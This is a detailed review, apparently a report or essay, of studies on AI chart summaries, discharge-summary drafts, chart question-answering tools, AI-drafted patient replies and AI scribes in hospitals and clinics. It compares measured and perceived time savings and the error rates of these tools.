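NYU Langone Health in New York introduced an earlier version of the tool in November 2024. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) followed 22 volunteer clinicians who had taken part in digital projects before. Signal had complete data for 17 of them. Their average chart review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit in the three months before the tool arrived to 3 minutes 4 seconds in the three months after. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and six of the 17 became slower.

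The six clinicians who had spent the longest on chart review saved an average of 49 seconds per visit, while the other 11 saved one second. This makes sense, because someone who spends only two minutes skimming the last note has little time to save. But some of the slow reviewers may have had a few unusually slow months before the tool arrived, and would have sped up anyway. Silberlust and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had no comparison group to test it.

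Twelve of the 22 clinicians said the tool saved them time, but only seven said it made them more efficient overall. Five sometimes skipped the full notes and relied on the summary. Skipping the notes may account for most of the time the tool could save, but it also removes the check that would catch a mistake. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots.

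Clinicians left feedback on 444 summaries. They described 269 as useful and accurate, 86 as too short or missing something important, 80 as too long or partly irrelevant, and 13 as containing inaccurate or made-up information. When NYU and Epic staff reviewed those 13, they found that some were correct and the clinician had overlooked the information in the chart. Another 44 summaries took too long to appear, and the EHR's log did not record that waiting time.

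The University of California, San Diego, tested an even earlier version before releasing it to clinicians. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians tried the tool on recent patients' records in a test copy of the EHR. They rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and wrote comments on 147.

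| What the comments mentioned | Number of comments |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant content | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Limits on how much the tool could read | 27 |
| Formatting | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| Fabricated or wrong information | 5 |
| Slow to appear | 3 |
| Repetition | 2 |
| Possible bias | 1 |

Some of the missing information was in notes the tool had read. One summary did not mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist's note called it severe, an error that could delay treatment. The comment about bias was about a summary that left out a severe premenstrual disorder, even though the patient's medication for it had changed.

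The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, or around 6,000 words, including the summary itself. In one case, that left room for only two notes. Newer models can read far more, so this problem should now be easier to solve. Kahl and colleagues suspect that using the same prompt for every specialty contributed to the omissions, because an emergency physician and a family doctor need different facts. They did not measure time.

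### Two cancer services

Breast surgeons often see patients who had their scans and biopsies at another hospital. The records arrive as PDF files, and a physician assistant usually turns them into a short history before the surgeon sees the patient. Park, Sather and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, tested a tool that searched these files for relevant passages and had GPT-4o write the history with references to file names and page numbers.

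Staff used the AI summary tool for 62 patients in September 2025 and reported errors in 25 cases, or 40%. Clinicians judged the errors in 13 of these cases serious enough to affect treatment. Some summaries gave the wrong side for the cancer, described abnormal cells as cancer, or omitted a genetic variant. Others failed to mention that a biopsy clip, the tiny marker that shows a surgeon where the abnormal tissue is, had moved. Errors were most common in imaging, which accounted for 17 cases, 13 of them because information was missing. In an earlier test on 50 charts, only 44.4% of the summaries of MRI scans were complete.

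Even so, staff rated 84% of the summaries highly for accuracy and 81% highly for usefulness, though a mostly accurate summary can still contain a mistake that matters to the surgeon.

The tool did not clearly save time. Only eight people answered the final survey, and their median answer on whether it saved time was neutral. Mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly either. One respondent said preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". Another pointed out that checking the AI's text was a new step, because there had been nothing to proofread when they wrote the history from scratch. One respondent spent a lot of time rearranging summaries to match a particular surgeon's style.

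Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology departments use a program called The Daily Dose to send summaries by email. At 5 a.m., it retrieves each physician's appointments, and GPT-4o writes a short account of each patient's condition from notes, scans and laboratory reports. For new patients it also suggests clinical trials. A month after the launch, Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues surveyed the program's 110 users in Arizona, Florida and Minnesota, and 55 replied (*The Daily Dose*, 2026).

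Of the 55 respondents, 12 (21.8%) said the emails saved them no time, 18 estimated that they saved less than five minutes a day, 10 estimated five to ten minutes, 8 estimated ten to twenty, and 7 estimated more than twenty. Holmes and colleagues put the combined saving at about 560 minutes a day, which seems to assume that the top group saved an average of roughly 45 minutes each. If those seven people saved only 20 minutes each, the total would be about 380 minutes, or seven minutes per respondent. Nobody checked the estimates against logs, and people who liked the emails may have been more likely to reply.

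Respondents found the summaries especially helpful when covering for a colleague. Some said that some summaries were wrong or left out critical information, but the survey did not count these errors. Some of the suggested trials were also unsuitable for the patient.

### Discharge summaries at Stanford

A discharge summary tells a patient's other clinicians what happened in hospital. April Liang, a Stanford hospital physician who co-authored the pilot study, estimates that writing one takes her 15 to 30 minutes (Stanford University, *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*). The summary's longest part is often the hospital course, an account of the illness and treatment from admission to discharge.

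François Grolleau and colleagues built a tool called MedAgentBrief to draft this part. Each night, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a first version from the admission assessment and the latest note. It then revised that version using the notes in date order, checked the statements against the notes, and added references, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The final version had a one-line description of the patient, a summary of each medical problem and a narrative of the stay. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the paper on the tool's development, found that with every model tested, this process preserved more key facts than a single prompt but cost more.

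From 1 August to 11 October 2025, the 11 hospitalists (physicians who care for hospital patients) on a 24-bed unit in Redwood City received the drafts by email each morning. They could use, edit or ignore them. The tool wrote a new draft for each patient every night, producing 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. The hospitalists used AI text in 219 (57%) of the final summaries.

The hospitalists also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged 88 harmless even if unedited, 11 capable of mild harm, and one likely to cause moderate harm. Only 12 of the 100 were drafts they had not used, so if they rejected drafts partly because of errors, the true error rates were probably higher.

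*AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) lists three causes of the omissions: events that happened after the overnight draft, laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, and details the model had not recognized as important. A better model would help only with the third. For the others, the hospital would have to run the tool later in the day and give it more of the record.

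The draft that the hospitalist rated as likely to cause moderate harm concerned a patient who had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had completed a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have misunderstood why the patient was still taking antibiotics. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk. This disagreement shows how much such harm ratings depend on the rater.

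More than 65% of the hospitalists reported saving time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved over 15 minutes per summary. Among the seven with baseline data in the EHR's log, five reduced their median time per summary by up to 2.9 minutes, and two became slower. The difference was not statistically significant, and the hospitalists did not finish their summaries noticeably sooner after discharge.

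According to Stanford University, the researchers' explanation is that revising a draft feels like less effort than starting from a blank page. That is plausible, but the log may also have left out part of the saving. It measured time spent on the discharge summary, so it might not have counted minutes hospitalists no longer spent reading old notes elsewhere in the EHR. Even so, those minutes are unlikely to raise the saving from three minutes to 15 for many of them.

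Average work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on the Stanford scale, where the usual threshold for burnout is 1.33. Only ten hospitalists answered both surveys, and two of the ten became more exhausted. The study had no comparison group, so a quieter autumn or a change in staffing could have produced the same result. The researchers did not report after-hours work. They warned that hospitals could cancel out the benefit by using it to justify giving physicians more patients.

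Hospitals seem to find drafts of the hospital course more useful than summaries for outpatient visits. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from an Epic conference, describes a presentation by a health system in Hartford that had tried both. Outpatient use "dropped quickly", while the hospital team was very happy with the drafts, which were exactly what it wanted. A likely reason is that someone has to write the hospital course anyway, so a good draft saves some of that writing, while an outpatient summary gives the clinician one more thing to read.

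Summaries written by physicians also need substantial revision. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the physician-written ones.

### Tools that answer questions about the chart

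Some tools answer users' questions instead of producing a standard summary. Scout, built at Duke University's health system, searches notes, test results and uploaded documents and links each statement in its answer to the source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested the tool with 20 physicians, nurses and other staff from seven specialties.

Senior physicians designed tasks that resembled real work, such as filling in a form for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. Each participant completed the task for ten real patients, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone, and which came first was chosen at random. This crossover design compares people with themselves, so a naturally fast worker can't distort the result by ending up in one group.

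Tasks took an average of 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6%. The Scout time includes typing the question and waiting for the answer. Task load, measured on the NASA scale without its question on physical demand, fell from 32.8 to 24.1 out of 100, mostly because of lower effort and mental demand.

The physicians who designed the tasks graded all 200 results without knowing which tool the participant had used. Results produced with Scout were about as accurate and relevant as the others, and scored 0.84 points higher out of 10 for completeness. Yet participants thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they found themselves.

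The researchers also had a language model check 70 of Scout's answers against the charts. It flagged 27 fabrications and 24 statements that contradicted the record, and found neither in 47 of the answers. The researchers then checked all 187 statements about five patients by hand. Of the 17 statements the model had flagged, 11 had support in the chart, two were correct but lacked a proper reference, and four were real errors. Automated checks can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, although they may also miss omissions, which the researchers did not study in depth.

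This matters for the figures from ChatEHR, a similar tool at Stanford. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used a related method to check a sample of its summaries and estimated an average of 0.73 fabrications and 1.60 contradictions of the record per summary. If their checker was wrong as often as Duke's, the true numbers would be much lower, but even one error in every two summaries would be a reason to check them.

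Stanford offered ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice practitioners in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users opened 23,000 sessions, or fewer than two per user per week. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports similarly modest use at a European university hospital, where 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with a chart assistant in five months. At Duke, 213 people tried Scout during a pilot that ran alongside the trial, and about 70 were using it each week by the end. These tools may be worth having for an occasional difficult question, but most clinicians evidently don't use them to prepare for every visit.

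Shah and colleagues estimate that Stanford's whole ChatEHR programme, including automated tasks that need no conversation, saved $6 million in its first year. For the chat tool, they multiplied the number of users by an assumed number of minutes saved and a typical hourly wage. Because the minutes saved were assumed, the result isn't evidence that anyone's working day became shorter.

### Measured time and perceived time

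None of these studies reports whether clinicians did less after-hours work.

| Study | Design | Setting | Measured time | Perceived time | After-hours result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | Randomised, 284 clinicians | Outpatient clinics | 1.2 seconds less per visit | None reported | None reported |
| Silberlust and colleagues | Before and after, 17 clinicians timed | Outpatient clinics | 18 seconds less per visit, not significant | 55% said it saved time | None reported |
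| Stanford discharge pilot | Before and after, 11 hospitalists | Hospital unit | Up to 2.9 minutes less per summary, not significant | Nearly a third said it saved over 15 minutes per summary | None reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Randomised crossover, 20 participants | Set tasks | 3.6 minutes less per task | Time pressure 11 points lower out of 100 | Not measured |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 summaries | Test copy of the EHR | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
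| Park and colleagues | Pilot, 62 patients | Breast surgery clinic | Not measured | Neutral | Not measured |
| Holmes and colleagues | Survey, 55 respondents | Radiation oncology clinics | Not measured | 27% said it saved 10 minutes or more a day | Not measured |
| Shah and colleagues | Monitoring of use and errors | Hospitals and clinics | Not measured | None reported | None reported |

When researchers asked clinicians about time and also measured it in daily practice, the clinicians' impressions were more favourable than the logged times. A health system that relied on a survey to decide whether to buy one of these tools would probably overestimate the minutes saved.

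The University of North Carolina is enrolling outpatient doctors in a trial of brief AI summaries that will measure workload and time in the EHR, according to Tundra Space's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden*. The trial would have to report after-hours time separately to show an effect on evening work.

### Why set tasks show larger savings

Scout's saving of 3.6 minutes per task is about 180 times the saving per visit at UCLA. One reason is that participants had to use Scout for half of their patients, while UCLA's clinicians could ignore the summaries. If a tool cut chart review by 37.6%, as Scout did for its tasks, and a review took 3 minutes 22 seconds, as at NYU, a clinician would save roughly 76 seconds per use. If she used it for only 14.2% of her patients, her average saving would drop to about 11 seconds per visit. Low use would therefore account for most of the difference.

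Familiarity with the patient probably explains some of the rest. Gao and colleagues excluded anyone who already knew the patients in the tasks. Many outpatients return to the same clinician, who may remember them and need only the last note. Comments from users fit this explanation. Mayo's clinicians valued the emails when covering for colleagues, and Liang found Stanford's drafts most useful for long-stay patients she had met shortly before discharge.

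The tasks also required a written product. Scout could find the facts and put them into the required format, which saved both searching and typing. In the clinic, chart review usually doesn't produce a document or have a fixed end. A physician with five minutes before the next patient may read the summary and then spend the remaining time on the notes, which would leave her better prepared but wouldn't save time.

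Checking takes longer when a mistake could harm someone. Scout's participants had to verify their answers, but no prescription or operation depended on those answers. The breast surgery staff were preparing for real consultations, and some found that making corrections used up the time they had saved on typing.

The studies also measured time differently. Scout's times covered the whole task. The NYU figures came from Signal, which leaves out most quiet reading, so they may have missed some of the time saved.

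Part of the gap may come from differences between the tools. Scout could search the whole record and answer a specific question, while Epic's tool summarised a limited number of notes. Nobody has tested the two in the same clinic, so we don't know how much of Scout's advantage would remain if they were. Gao and colleagues expect larger savings in practice, because some tasks, such as completing long registry forms, take far more than ten minutes. They may well be right about those tasks, but coordinators and research staff do much of that work, so physicians who finish their notes after hours might not benefit.

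Even set tasks don't always become faster with summaries. In the heart failure test in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, access to AI summaries did not significantly shorten chart review overall. Physicians who often relied on the summaries did finish sooner without losing accuracy, but they may already have been faster workers. *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which a digital tool that summarised and visualised complex cases helped physicians write better case summaries and care plans in about the same time. Access to more notes without the tool made no difference to quality.

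## AI-drafted replies to patient messages

AI-drafted replies can replace text that clinicians would otherwise type, so they look like a more direct way to save time than chart summaries. Several American health systems began testing them within months of GPT-4's release in 2023. Most tests in working clinics used Epic's tool.

### How a draft is made

The early version of Epic's tool used two language models. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. GPT-3.5 Turbo first sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. The software then sent GPT-4 the prompt written for that category, the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments.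 The clinician saw the draft with the message and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. Nothing went to the patient until the clinician had reviewed the text.

The woman who stopped taking her ramipril asked whether to bring her blood pressure monitor on Wednesday and, much further down in her message, mentioned a tight feeling in her chest. An AI could draft a reply with an instruction to bring the monitor and some sympathy about her cough, which would save her doctor some typing. The doctor would still have to read the whole message, notice the chest symptom, check the record and probably telephone her.

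Before Stanford introduced the tool in 2023, its clinicians took an average of 113 seconds from opening a message to starting the reply, and another 147 seconds to write it. A draft mainly shortens the writing, although it may also save a search if it includes details such as the date of the next appointment. It lengthens the reading because it adds text. At Stanford's pace, a physician who answers 15 messages a day spends about 37 minutes writing. Drafts that cut this by a quarter would save her nine minutes if she used one every time, but only two minutes if she used one for every fifth message.

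### The first studies

Stanford's pilot ran for five weeks in July and August 2023 and included 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available when they replied. Primary care pharmacists used 44% and primary care nurses 11%. Reading and writing together took about 12 seconds longer per reply than in an earlier five-week period, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

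The 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot nevertheless reported lower task load and less work exhaustion. Average task load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 on a 0–100 version of the physician task load scale, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on the 0–4 Stanford scale. The pilot had no control group.

The University of California, San Diego, ran a stronger test the same summer. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or after a three-week wait. They also followed 70 colleagues who never got the tool. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which was not statistically significant. Before the study, a physician typically read for 26 seconds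 and wrote for 70, so these changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% time saving, so it could have missed a smaller one.

One of their examples shows why writing took almost as long. A patient had written about knee and elbow pain. The 103-word draft mentioned a possible X-ray or referral for physical therapy and explained where test results would appear. In her 59-word reply, the physician kept only the draft's first sentence, which said she was glad the knee had improved. She then wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

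### Drafts for messages nobody answers

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 clinicians and support staff at NYU Langone Health used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies they received from October 2023 to August 2024. The share they used rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved the prompts. Physicians preferred short drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a single style was unlikely to suit everyone who shared an inbox.

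The tool wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Some messages need no written answer, for example when the patient is only saying thank you or a nurse has already called. Drafts for these messages give staff more to look at.

Turnaround time fell by 6.76%, which NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts at about 20 seconds per message. These figures imply an original turnaround of about five minutes, so they probably describe how long staff took to deal with a message, not how long the patient waited. If 20 of every 100 messages got a reply and each reply took 20 seconds less, staff would save 400 seconds, but they would lose all of it if they spent five seconds looking at each of the other 80 drafts.

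A tool could avoid some of this waste by writing a draft only when a clinician asks for one, or by first predicting whether the message needs an answer. If it wrongly predicted that no answer was needed, the clinician would get no draft, but the message would still be in the inbox.

### Reading against typing in Groningen

In the Groningen study, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues looked more closely at what clinicians did with each draft. From March to June 2024, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies, starting with the draft for 58% of them. The researchers used a word-matching score to separate replies that kept a meaningful part of the draft from those that kept almost none. The table shows medians, so reading and writing times do not add up to the total.

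| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| Started with the draft, kept less than 10% | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| Started with the draft, kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept part of the draft wrote faster than those who started with a blank reply, but they had spent longer reading, and the four-second difference in total time was not significant. Their replies were about 60% longer, and in effect they produced a word every 1.4 seconds instead of every 2.6. Patients may appreciate a fuller answer, but the study did not measure this.

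Replies were slowest when the clinician started with the draft and then discarded nearly all of it. Some clinicians may have chosen the draft by mistake. The division between the last two rows is also rough, because on a second score, even replies that supposedly kept almost none of the draft overlapped with it considerably.

Clinicians chose when to use a draft, presumably when it suited the message, so the study can't show that drafts would have saved time on the messages they answered from scratch. Neurologists started with the draft for 95% of their replies and oncologists for 21%, although every specialty had the same prompts.

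The hospital had also instructed the model to give no medical advice, to comply with European rules on medical devices. This makes a draft less useful when the patient asks a medical question. In one example, a patient asked about a stool test after a stomach infection, and the draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take three weeks. The physician recommended waiting four weeks for the patient's particular test and explained what might follow if the result was high.

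### How much a clinician has to change

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College tried to estimate editing work without timing anyone. They collected 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural health system. They trained models on most of these exchanges and tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

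For each test message, they compared the AI draft with a reply a clinician had written. A language model checked which sentences in the clinician's reply had a match in the draft. Two percentages follow from this. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. The researchers combined them into one score:

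edit score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician wants to send five, and two of those are already in the draft. Recall is 40%, precision is 20%, and the score is 27%. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 27% reduction in editing. The clinician would delete eight sentences and write three, instead of writing five from scratch. Whether she saves 27% of her time depends on how quickly she can decide what to delete, because the formula counts a deletion and an addition as equal work.

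The best models scored 25% to 26%. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, and another was a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the task. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 24%. By this measure, the best models' drafts were about as useful as a colleague's, and the low scores mainly reflect how differently clinicians answer the same message.

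Small models with minimal instructions also asked about symptoms too rarely, in 2% of drafts compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took medication for acid reflux and reported persistent nausea. The draft gave advice about her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. An edit like this changes the whole purpose of the message, so the draft saves the physician almost no work. Training the models on what good replies contain raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%.

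In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Timothy Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says physicians he works with report that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft will help substantially only if clinicians need to edit less than 30% of it, and thinks that editing 75% may take longer than starting afresh. The Groningen times fit his second point, but neither the 30% nor the 75% figure comes from an experiment.

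Comparing a draft with one clinician's reply probably overstates the editing needed, because it counts every acceptable difference as a change. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate drafts for 51 messages directly, without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, compared with 1.46 for a hospital-run system using GPT-4.1 and 1.41 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older trials may therefore underestimate how much time current tools can save, but Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time.

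*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues that linked physicians' edits to the time they took. Changes to the clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling changes took the most time in total because they were so frequent. The two kinds of edits probably need different remedies. Giving the AI access to the clinic's calendar and booking rules might prevent many scheduling errors, while a physician who disagrees with an interpretation has to go back to the chart and think. San Diego's physicians had already complained in 2023 that the drafts recommended appointments too often.

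### Turnaround and evening replies at Columbia

The largest study covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, from March 2023 to May 2025. Columbia introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that overall turnaround time was 8.6% longer after the tool arrived, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. These two results explain why *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) mentions faster replies in its title but a longer turnaround in its summary.

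If patients waited an average of ten hours before the tool arrived, they would have waited nearly 10.9 hours afterwards. Those whose clinicians used a draft got an answer sooner, so the other patients must have waited longer than before. A few extra seconds of reading per message can't directly explain a delay of most of an hour. An increase in messages might explain it, or clinicians may have answered the messages with good drafts first and left the difficult ones until later.

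The 29.5% figure is also a poor guide to what a draft would do for a difficult message. Clinicians tend to use the better drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated check found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they did not. Simple questions probably produce better drafts, and clinicians would have answered many of them quickly anyway.

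After-hours work did not fall overall, and the estimated change of 0.61 percentage points was not statistically significant. When patients asked about test results during the day, the share of replies sent after hours was 3.67 percentage points lower among clinicians who used drafts. When patients wrote outside working hours, that share was 4.52 points higher with drafts. Yesil's explanation is that drafts helped clinicians answer routine questions before leaving, but also made it easier to reply to late messages from home.

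That is plausible, but the after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours, and clinicians who like to clear their inbox in the evening may simply use more drafts then. The share of replies sent after hours also doesn't measure how long clinicians spend on them. If a physician sends ten evening replies in 20 minutes instead of 30, she saves ten minutes, but the share would not change.

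### Does a draft make it easier to start?

Supporters of drafted replies argue that time saved is the wrong measure. After a full clinic, starting a reply may be harder than typing it, and a draft gives the physician something to work from. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues raise this possibility, though they did not measure it. Some of the San Diego physicians valued the drafts as a starting point, and one said the empathetic tone "makes me feel better sending it". *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that many clinicians felt less burdened even though measured time savings were inconsistent.

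The fall in task load at Stanford is the main numerical evidence for this argument, but it looks weaker when compared with how much each group used the tool. Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice practitioners used an average of 1.1 drafts each in five weeks, yet average task load fell from 64.7 to 48.5 among the 21 who answered the survey. Even if those 21 accounted for all of the group's use, they averaged only about three drafts each, which is unlikely to have made five weeks of work feel that much lighter. The clinicians' optimism about the tool, or a quieter period in the clinic, probably accounts for much of the change.

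Low use of the drafts also casts some doubt on the argument. If drafts made starting a reply much easier, clinicians at Stanford and NYU would probably have used more than one in five. Even a rejected draft may help, because a physician who disagrees with it may see at once what she wants to write. But she still has to read it, and NYU Tandon warns that the mental work of reviewing drafts may offset the time saved. The benefit is most plausible for frequent users, such as Stanford's primary care pharmacists, who were also the group most likely to recommend the drafts.

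Even if drafts make replies easier to start, they could either reduce or increase a clinician's evening work. She might answer three more messages before going home, or she might open the inbox at 9 p.m. because each reply seems like a small task. A clinic could encourage replying before going home and discourage replying at night by holding routine messages that arrive at night until morning, provided someone on duty checks them for urgent problems.

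## AI scribes and after-hours charting

The strongest evidence on whether AI can reduce after-hours work comes from studies of AI scribes, which draft the visit note. Clinicians spend more of their EHR time on notes than on any other task, and notes are the task they most often finish at night. Every visit needs a note, so small savings add up over a day, and the EHR logs the time clinicians spend writing. Researchers have run randomised trials of scribes and compared thousands of clinicians with and without them. Most of these studies found that notes took less time, but their results differ on whether clinicians worked less in the evening.

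### From recording to signed note

*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* describes a University of Chicago pilot in which clinicians asked the patient for consent and recorded the visit with an app on their own phones or tablets. Speech recognition software transcribes this kind of recording, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician corrects the draft, moves it into the EHR if the app hasn't already done so, and signs it.

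Clinicians can finish a note during the clinic if the draft arrives quickly. *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* reports that, at one health system, the median time the scribe Abridge took to produce a draft fell from 76 seconds in July 2023 to 38 seconds by April 2024. Some clinicians there completed the note before seeing the next patient.

Some early services had a person edit the draft before returning it to the physician. If that takes three hours, a physician whose last visit ends at 4:30 p.m. gets her note at 7:30 p.m. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study that compared 99 clinicians using an early version of DAX, a scribe now sold by Microsoft, with similar colleagues. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but after-hours EHR time rose significantly. *Enhancing clinical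 documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* suggests that the wait for the human editor is a possible reason.

### The randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the largest randomised trial with an untreated control group, which ran at UCLA from November 2024 to January 2025. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use DAX, use a competing scribe called Nabla, or work as usual. Physicians with Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 17.2%. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. The plausible ranges for the two products overlap, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better.

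UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds for physicians given Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial to 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. The control group, which had no scribe, became 18 seconds faster. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or about six minutes over 15 visits.

Without a control group, all 41 seconds would have been credited to Nabla. The UCLA researchers had expected this kind of problem. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, lists seasonal and December holiday effects among the reasons for randomising.

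Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, the notes for those visits took about 78 seconds less each. The trial's abstract includes no after-hours result.

Afshar and colleagues tested an AI scribe in a trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes its stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, starting at randomly assigned times. The 66 clinicians worked in outpatient clinics in two states and wrote 71,487 notes over 24 weeks, 38% of them with the scribe. They spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day on notes when they had the scribe. Their scores for exhaustion and detachment also fell by 0.44 points on the five-point Stanford scale, although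 they knew when they had the scribe and may have expected to feel better. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* presents the trial as a model for other health systems to test and introduce the technology.

In a randomised trial of AI scribes, clinicians' work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, with a plausible range of 5 to 54 minutes. This is the best evidence from a randomised trial that scribes reduce after-hours work, but the result depends on a small number of very long days. The fall was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the longest 3% of daily observations.

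One reason to keep those days is that a physician who saves up a week of notes and spends five hours on them on Sunday has the problem a scribe should help with. But a few such days can occur by chance in one part of a trial, and with 66 clinicians they can move the average a long way. After-hours work also fell by more than note-writing did, which is a little odd. Clinicians might have used the time saved during the day to clear other tasks, or the true effect may be towards the lower end of the range.

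In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers at Duke use two AI scribes one after the other, in random order. The product the volunteers preferred also saved them 3.2 more minutes a day on notes than the other. The researchers found no meaningful difference in pajama time, which they suggest may be due to the choice of participants and the timing of the study. Because both groups used a scribe, the trial is much better for comparing the two products than for measuring the effect of either against using no scribe.

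### The five-centre study

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It used Epic's logs for 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. It compared the change in working time among the 1,809 clinicians who received access to an AI scribe with the change among clinicians who did not have a scribe in the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect everyone, such as a quiet December.

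Adopters of AI scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes (3%) in the EHR and 16.0 fewer minutes (10%) on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Documentation time fell by more than total EHR time, so they probably spent some of the saved time on other work in the EHR.

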